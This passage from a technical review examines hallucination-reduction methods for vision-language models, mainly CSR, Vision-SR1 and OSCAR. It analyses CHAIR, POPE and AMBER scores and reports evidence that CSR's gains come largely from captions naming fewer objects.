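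Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, obtained a large part of this gain without training. They score the whole sentence and each noun in it separately against the image, then take the average:

$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s)=\frac{\text{CLIPScore}(s)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CLIPScore}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

Here n₁ to n_N are the nouns in sentence s. A wrongly added "chair" now gets its own low score, even if the rest of the sentence is mostly right. On the COCO part of the 28-caption test, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 62.2%, and on images with less familiar objects it rose from 12.4% to 46.6%. The image encoder evidently captures many of the objects that a single score for the whole sentence misses.

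Most of the false captions contain added objects, so the test favors a method that looks up each noun. That method does little to catch wrong relationships. But added objects are also the errors that CHAIR counts, so CSR could probably have used a better image score with almost no extra computation. Training CLIP further is riskier. Oh and Hwang found that the specially trained CLIP sometimes chose captions that replaced one object with another, such as dogs in place of children.

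These figures are for the CLIP models that OpenAI released in 2021. They are suitable for judging CSR but not newer encoders. Without special training, the best version of SigLIP, a similar model from 2023, found the true caption in 39.6% of cases in Liu and colleagues' test.

### Later ways of tying self-grades to the image

Two later methods replace CLIP with checks that the vision-language model performs itself. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, which appeared in August 2025 and at the ICLR conference in 2026, test whether the model's description of an image is good enough to stand in for the image. The model first writes a description, then its reasoning and an answer. In a second pass, the same model sees only the question and its own description. The visual reward is

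$$r_{\text{visual}}=\mathbb{I}[f_\theta(c,q)=a^*]+\alpha\,r_{\text{fmt}}$$

where c is the description, q the question, f_θ(c,q) the answer from the second pass and a\* the known correct answer. The first term is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise, and the second is a small bonus for following the required format. A separate reward covers the answer from the first pass. Training uses reinforcement learning on about 47,000 questions instead of DPO on preference pairs.

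With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model than LLaVA-1.5, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 41.5 to 52.2. Training on the same data with only the answer reward gave 50.7, so most of the gain came from training on known answers, and the visual reward added 1.5 points. On HallusionBench, which tests for answers that ignore or misread the picture, the visual reward raised accuracy from 66.6% to 68.9%.

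The reward checks whether a description is sufficient to answer the question, not whether it is true. A description can contain the right answer and also mention a chair that isn't in the image, or the model can guess the answer from the question alone. Li and colleagues measured how often the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly from an inadequate description. They report averages of 9.8% with the visual reward and 10.1% without it, but the simple average of their seven benchmark figures is 8.7% in both cases. There is little evidence that the reward made this model rely less on guessing.

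OSCAR, which Chen and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses a model's ability to recognize errors it fails to avoid when writing. They had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 photographs and then asked it about each object it had wrongly named, for example "Is there a clock in the image?" Deleting from the captions the objects that the model now said were absent lowered CHAIR_S from 49.0% to 36.0%. But they asked only about objects known to be absent, so the test doesn't show how often the model would deny objects that are there.

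OSCAR searches through possible answers sentence by sentence, as CSR does, but it also completes each partial answer to see where it leads. Every sentence receives the sum of two rewards:

- the probability that the model answers "No" when asked whether the sentence mentions anything absent from the image;
- the model's rating of the completed answer's quality, from 0 to 1, which becomes 0 if the answer names an object missing from COCO's human-made labels.

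After three rounds of DPO, CHAIR_S fell from 49.0% to 27.6% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and from 44.8% to 5.4% on the larger one. This result depends heavily on the human labels. After one round on the smaller model, CHAIR_S was 45.6% with only the model's own sentence checks, 44.0% with only the second reward, and 32.0% with both. The labels also cover the same 80 kinds of object that CHAIR counts, so OSCAR's training is very close to the test. On AMBER, another hallucination test, the smaller model's captions covered 45.7% of the objects present, down from 49.6%.

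Neither paper compares its method with CSR. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, CSR lowered CHAIR_S from 48.8% to 21.0%, which looks better than OSCAR's 27.6%, but the two groups ran separate tests, and small differences in images, prompts or caption length can shift the figure. CSR also has a practical advantage because it can train on any image with a prompt, while Vision-SR1 needs questions with known answers and OSCAR needs images with labelled objects.

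## What the hallucination tests show

CSR's main result, the fall in CHAIR_S, comes from captions of 500 randomly chosen COCO photographs. To interpret that fall, readers need to know how the test counts errors and what else changed in the captions.

### CHAIR and POPE

CHAIR checks each caption against COCO's human labels and gives two percentages:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all object mentions}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions naming an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

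Suppose a photograph shows a woman at a table with a cup, a bowl and a fork. The model writes, "A woman sits at a table. On the table is a cup, and beside it is a chair." The caption mentions objects five times (woman, table, table, cup, chair), and only the chair is wrong, so CHAIR_I is 20%. CHAIR_S counts the whole caption as one with an error, no matter how many errors it contains.

Leaving out the bowl and the fork doesn't worsen the model's score on either measure, but it lowers object recall, which is 60% here because the caption names three of the five kinds of object present. A model can also improve its CHAIR_I score by repeating correct objects. Here, CHAIR_I would rise to 25% without the second "table".

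POPE, by Li, Du and colleagues, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of captions. The score below is the percentage of correct answers. Some of the absent objects in the questions are chosen at random, some are common in the dataset, and some often appear alongside the objects in the picture.

### The 2024 results

Zhou and colleagues report these scores after three rounds of CSR. VILA is another open vision-language model, also with 7 billion parameters.

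| Model and training | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, base | 48.8 | 14.9 | 85.90 |
| with POVID | 35.2 | 8.3 | 86.90 |
| with RLHF-V | 29.7 | 7.5 | 86.20 |
| with plain self-rewarding | 24.0 | 6.7 | 86.88 |
| with CSR | 21.0 | 6.0 | 87.01 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, base | 48.3 | 14.1 | 85.90 |
| with plain self-rewarding | 37.0 | 8.8 | 86.58 |
| with CSR | 28.0 | 7.3 | 87.30 |
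| VILA 7B, base | 31.0 | 8.8 | 85.50 |
| with CSR | 28.0 | 8.2 | 87.31 |

CSR has the best score in every column, but plain self-rewarding, which has no image score, comes close on the smaller LLaVA. It lowers CHAIR_S by 24.8 points, about nine tenths of CSR's 27.8-point reduction. The 3-point gap amounts to 15 captions out of 500. If the two sets of captions were independent samples, the gap would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

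On the larger model, self-rewarding achieves just over half of CSR's improvement, and the 9-point gap is about three standard errors. This is the better evidence that CSR adds something to self-rewarding, although CSR's larger search may account for some of the gap. The improvement on VILA is again only 3 points, and VILA's CHAIR_I rose after the first round, from 7.9% to 8.2%.

### The 7.62% figure

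With CSR, the smaller LLaVA gains an average of 7.62% over its own base model, according to the results section of the CSR paper. The average lead over self-rewarding is 2.43%. The abstract reports the 7.62% as an improvement "over existing methods", which sounds like a lead over rival methods.

Both are relative gains in the benchmark average, which combines twelve scores, with each CHAIR percentage subtracted from 100. For the smaller model, the gain calculated from the published scores is slightly larger than the one in the text, at 8.2% (from 66.61 to 72.09). For the larger model, it is 5.7%, compared with 5.25% in the text. Zhou and colleagues do not explain these small differences.

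The two CHAIR scores, out of twelve scores in total, account for about 56% of the smaller model's gain. About 80% of the gain comes in the first round, which lowers CHAIR_S to 26.6%. The next two rounds lower it to 23.0% and then 21.0%, and two extra rounds bring it to 18.3%.

On the smaller model, about 45% of CSR's lead over self-rewarding comes from LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 questions about 24 images, and only 17% comes from CHAIR. Self-rewarding lowered the LLaVA-Bench score from 63.4 to 61.2, while CSR raised it to 71.1. CSR also scored higher than self-rewarding on the larger model, 74.7 to 65.6, so the gap is less likely to be an accident of such a small test.

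### Fewer errors, but also fewer objects

The CSR paper doesn't report object recall. Lee measured it in November 2026 for four public models built on the smaller LLaVA-1.5, including CSR (*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*). Each model described 500 COCO photographs in detail, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The name of the CSR file ends in "2Iteration", so it probably holds the model after two rounds instead of three. This should matter little, since CHAIR_I differs by only 0.1 points between those rounds in the CSR paper.

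CHAIR still improved, with CHAIR_S falling from 47.2% to 21.0% and CHAIR_I from 14.39% to 5.49%. But object recall also fell, from 80.5% to 66.0%, and the average caption named 2.2 different kinds of object instead of 3.2.

Lee also reports that 26.4% of the distinct objects named in a caption are absent from the image for the base model, compared with 11.4% for CSR. Together, these figures imply that with CSR the average caption lost about 0.6 wrong objects, or roughly 70% of them, and about 0.4 right ones, or nearly 20%.

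The F1 score combines these effects by taking the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of named objects that are really there). CSR's F1 was 1.2 points below the base model's (95% interval −3.1 to +0.9). On a second set of 500 COCO photographs, it was 2.0 points lower (interval −3.9 to −0.2). By this measure, the captions did not improve overall and may have become slightly worse. A user who minds false objects much more than missing ones could still prefer CSR's captions.

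### Making the base model stop earlier

Because hallucinations tend to come late in a caption, a model can avoid many of them by stopping sooner. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that deleting the fifth sentence from LLaVA-1.5's captions lowered CHAIR_S from 51.0% to 37.0%, while deleting the first lowered it only to 49.8%.

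Lee therefore asked how much of CSR's improvement the base model could match by stopping earlier. A model ends its caption by choosing a special end token. Lee added a constant b to that token's score at every step, which makes the model choose it sooner. With greedy decoding, the result is the original caption cut off at the first step t where

$$\ell_t(\text{end})+b\;\ge\;\max_{v\neq\text{end}}\ell_t(v)$$

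Here ℓ_t(v) is the log-probability of token v at step t. With b = 0 the caption is unchanged, and a larger b cuts it off earlier. Adjusting b requires no training and cannot improve the model's visual perception.

Lee chose b so that the base model's recall matched CSR's. To avoid fitting b to the images used for the comparison, Lee set it on half of the test images and compared the models on the other half, then swapped the halves. Lee repeated this over five random splits. These results come from the first COCO set. The base model's average of 7.4 mentions per caption is Lee's total of 3,711 mentions divided by 500 captions.

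| | Base model | CSR | Base model, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recall | 80.5% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| CHAIR_I | 14.4% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| CHAIR_S | 47.2% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| Object mentions per caption | 7.4 | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Words per caption | 89.7 | 75.1 | 49.2 |

Stopping early lowered CHAIR_I almost as much as CSR did, and lowered CHAIR_S slightly more. By Lee's measure, early stopping reproduced 86% of CSR's CHAIR_I gain on the first COCO set. CSR's gain was 8.90 points, of which 1.28 remained at equal recall (1 − 1.28/8.90 = 0.86).

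Lee repeated the comparison on the second COCO set and on AMBER, a separate test with 1,004 images for captioning. AMBER's CHAIR score measures the share of objects mentioned in a caption that aren't in the image, and its Cover score measures recall. CSR lowered the CHAIR score from 7.50% to 4.41% and Cover from 51.8% to 45.1%.

| Images | CSR's gain, in points | Gain left at equal recall (95% interval) | Share reproduced |
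|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, first set | 8.90 | 1.28 (−0.03 to 2.75) | 86% |
| COCO, second set | 9.62 | 2.46 (1.10 to 3.58) | 74% |
| AMBER | 3.09 | −0.10 (−0.70 to 0.55) | 103% |

CSR keeps an advantage of 1.3 to 2.5 points on COCO but none on AMBER. The interval for the 1.3-point advantage just includes zero, but it runs from 0.16 to 2.82 when the base model processes the images in smaller batches, which changes the token chosen in some near-ties.

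Even CSR's advantage on the first COCO set may come partly from repetition. Its captions average 6.2 object mentions, of which 5.5% are wrong. That is about 0.34 wrong mentions per caption, compared with about 0.29 in the shortened base captions. CSR has the lower percentage because it mentions correct objects more often, though it doesn't name more different correct objects.

Without further training, the base model may also hallucinate less when asked for a brief description than when its output is stopped early. When Lee asked it for one, CHAIR_I fell to 11.5% with recall still at 79.0%. Early stopping gave 13.2% at the same recall, although with 500 images that difference could be chance.

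### Why caption length hides the loss

The caption lengths in the CSR paper gave little sign of this problem. The smaller model's captions shrank only from 89.0 to 83.3 words over three rounds, and the larger model's grew from 89.7 to 107.8. Length would reveal the loss only if it tracked the number of objects in a caption, and CSR weakens that link. At equal recall, CSR's captions are about 1.5 times as long as the shortened base captions. When Lee matched word counts instead of recall, early stopping reproduced only 22% of CSR's gain on the first COCO set.

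An example from the CSR paper suggests that commentary fills the extra space. The larger LLaVA's original caption of a family beside a large animal mentions benches, umbrellas, a clock and a handbag. After three rounds of CSR, the caption keeps to the woman, the child and the animal, and ends by calling the scene a "memorable and educational experience for the child". Such a sentence lengthens the caption without adding an object that CHAIR could mark as wrong.

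Lee also tried the reverse, lowering the end token's score so that CSR would write more. Captions grew from 75 to 90 words but recovered only 4% of the lost recall. Of the 529 object mentions this added, 19 named a new kind of object. The base model's captions of the same images included 47% of the objects that CSR had missed. CSR's training therefore did more than change where the model stops, since the model leaves out objects even when it writes more. Early stopping is useful for judging the size of CSR's gain, but it doesn't explain how CSR achieves it, and Lee doesn't claim that it does.

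A method can lose this much recall and still keep some of its gain. RLAIF-V, which trains on the judgments of open AI models, had a recall of 68.4%, almost as low as CSR's, but it still beat the early-stopped base model by 4.3 points on the first COCO set and 5.0 on the second. On AMBER it kept an advantage of 3.6 points and lost only 1.8 points of Cover. Its advantage at equal recall was 3.0 points larger than CSR's on the first COCO set (interval 1.4 to 4.6).

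Lee's study covers one base model, one prompt and greedy decoding, and both sets of photographs come from COCO. It tests for wrong objects but not for wrong colors or relationships. The larger LLaVA might have lost less recall, since its captions grew longer, but caption length predicts recall poorly in the smaller model.

### Does CSR make more use of the image?

Zhou and colleagues map the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next token. They interpret the increased weight on certain image tokens after CSR as better alignment between image and text. However, more attention to the image doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer. Lee tested the effect on object words directly.

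Lee measured how CSR changed the probability of each object word in the base model's captions. On average, CSR lowered the log-probability of wrong objects by 0.27 and raised that of right ones by 0.05, a difference of 0.32. When Lee replaced each photograph with an unrelated one, the difference grew to 0.51. It should have shrunk if CSR had taught the model to check objects against the image. With RLAIF-V, replacing the photographs reduced the difference from 4.21 to 0.85.

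This suggests that CSR learned which objects are risky to mention in a given text more than it learned to look for them in the image. The test uses captions that CSR did not write, so it could miss changes that appear only when CSR generates the captions itself.

The POPE results support the same conclusion. Averaged over the three kinds of question, Lee measured 86.9% accuracy both before and after CSR. Zhou and colleagues report nearly the same score for CSR, 87.01%, but a lower one for the base model, 85.90%. They took most of their baseline figures from the group's POVID paper, so a difference in test setup may have produced the apparent gain.

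### Later comparisons and newer models

Scores for the same method vary widely between papers. Lu and colleagues list the smaller CSR model at 28.0% on CHAIR_S, 7 points above the figure that Zhou and colleagues and Lee both report, and do not say how they obtained it. They list POVID at 33.6%, but Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, measured 45.8% for the released POVID model, and Lee measured 58.0%, which is worse than the base model. Small differences in the 2024 table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

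Lim and colleagues' results also show that CSR is not the only method that loses coverage. Their own method, which trains LLaVA-1.5 on corrected versions of its answers, lowered CHAIR_S from 51.4% to 12.2%, but it also lowered AMBER's Cover score from 50.5% to 40.8%. Not every method loses coverage, though. They list oDPO, which uses preference pairs from GPT-4V, at 34.3% on CHAIR_S with a Cover score of 53.4%, higher than the base model's. That result comes from oDPO's developers.

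Newer models of similar size have improved in a different way. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, tested several on 500 COCO photographs:

| Model | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Object recall | Tokens per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 50.0% | 14.0% | 80.1% | 118 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.4% | 7.6% | 70.4% | 188 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 57.8% | 9.5% | 78.8% | 402 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 58.0% | 11.0% | 79.5% | 437 |

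Qwen3-VL scores worse than LLaVA-1.5 on CHAIR_S, but its captions are more than three times as long and so have more chances to include at least one error. Some of the errors are also false alarms, such as counting the color orange as the fruit or counting the dog in "no dog" as present. Wang and Lai attribute 127 of Qwen3-VL's 440 apparent hallucinations to such mistakes, compared with 9 of LLaVA's 431. Without them, CHAIR_S is 46.0% for Qwen3-VL and 49.4% for LLaVA.

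The difference in coverage is clearer on AMBER. Qwen3-VL's CHAIR score is 7.6%, almost the same as LLaVA's 7.7%, but its Cover score is 74.5% compared with 51.7%. In *SAVAA*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar values for Qwen3-VL and for InternVL3.5 8B, another recent model. These models describe much more of the image than LLaVA at about the same error rate, whereas CSR lowered both LLaVA's error rate and how much of the image it described.

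These scores are for the models as released, so they don't show what effect CSR would have on these models. The nearest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who also train on pairs of answers the model wrote, but create the bad answer by inserting hallucinations. Their method lowered CHAIR_S from 44.4% to 23.8% on Qwen2-VL 7B, a 2024 model. They don't report recall, so some of that improvement may come from the model naming fewer objects.
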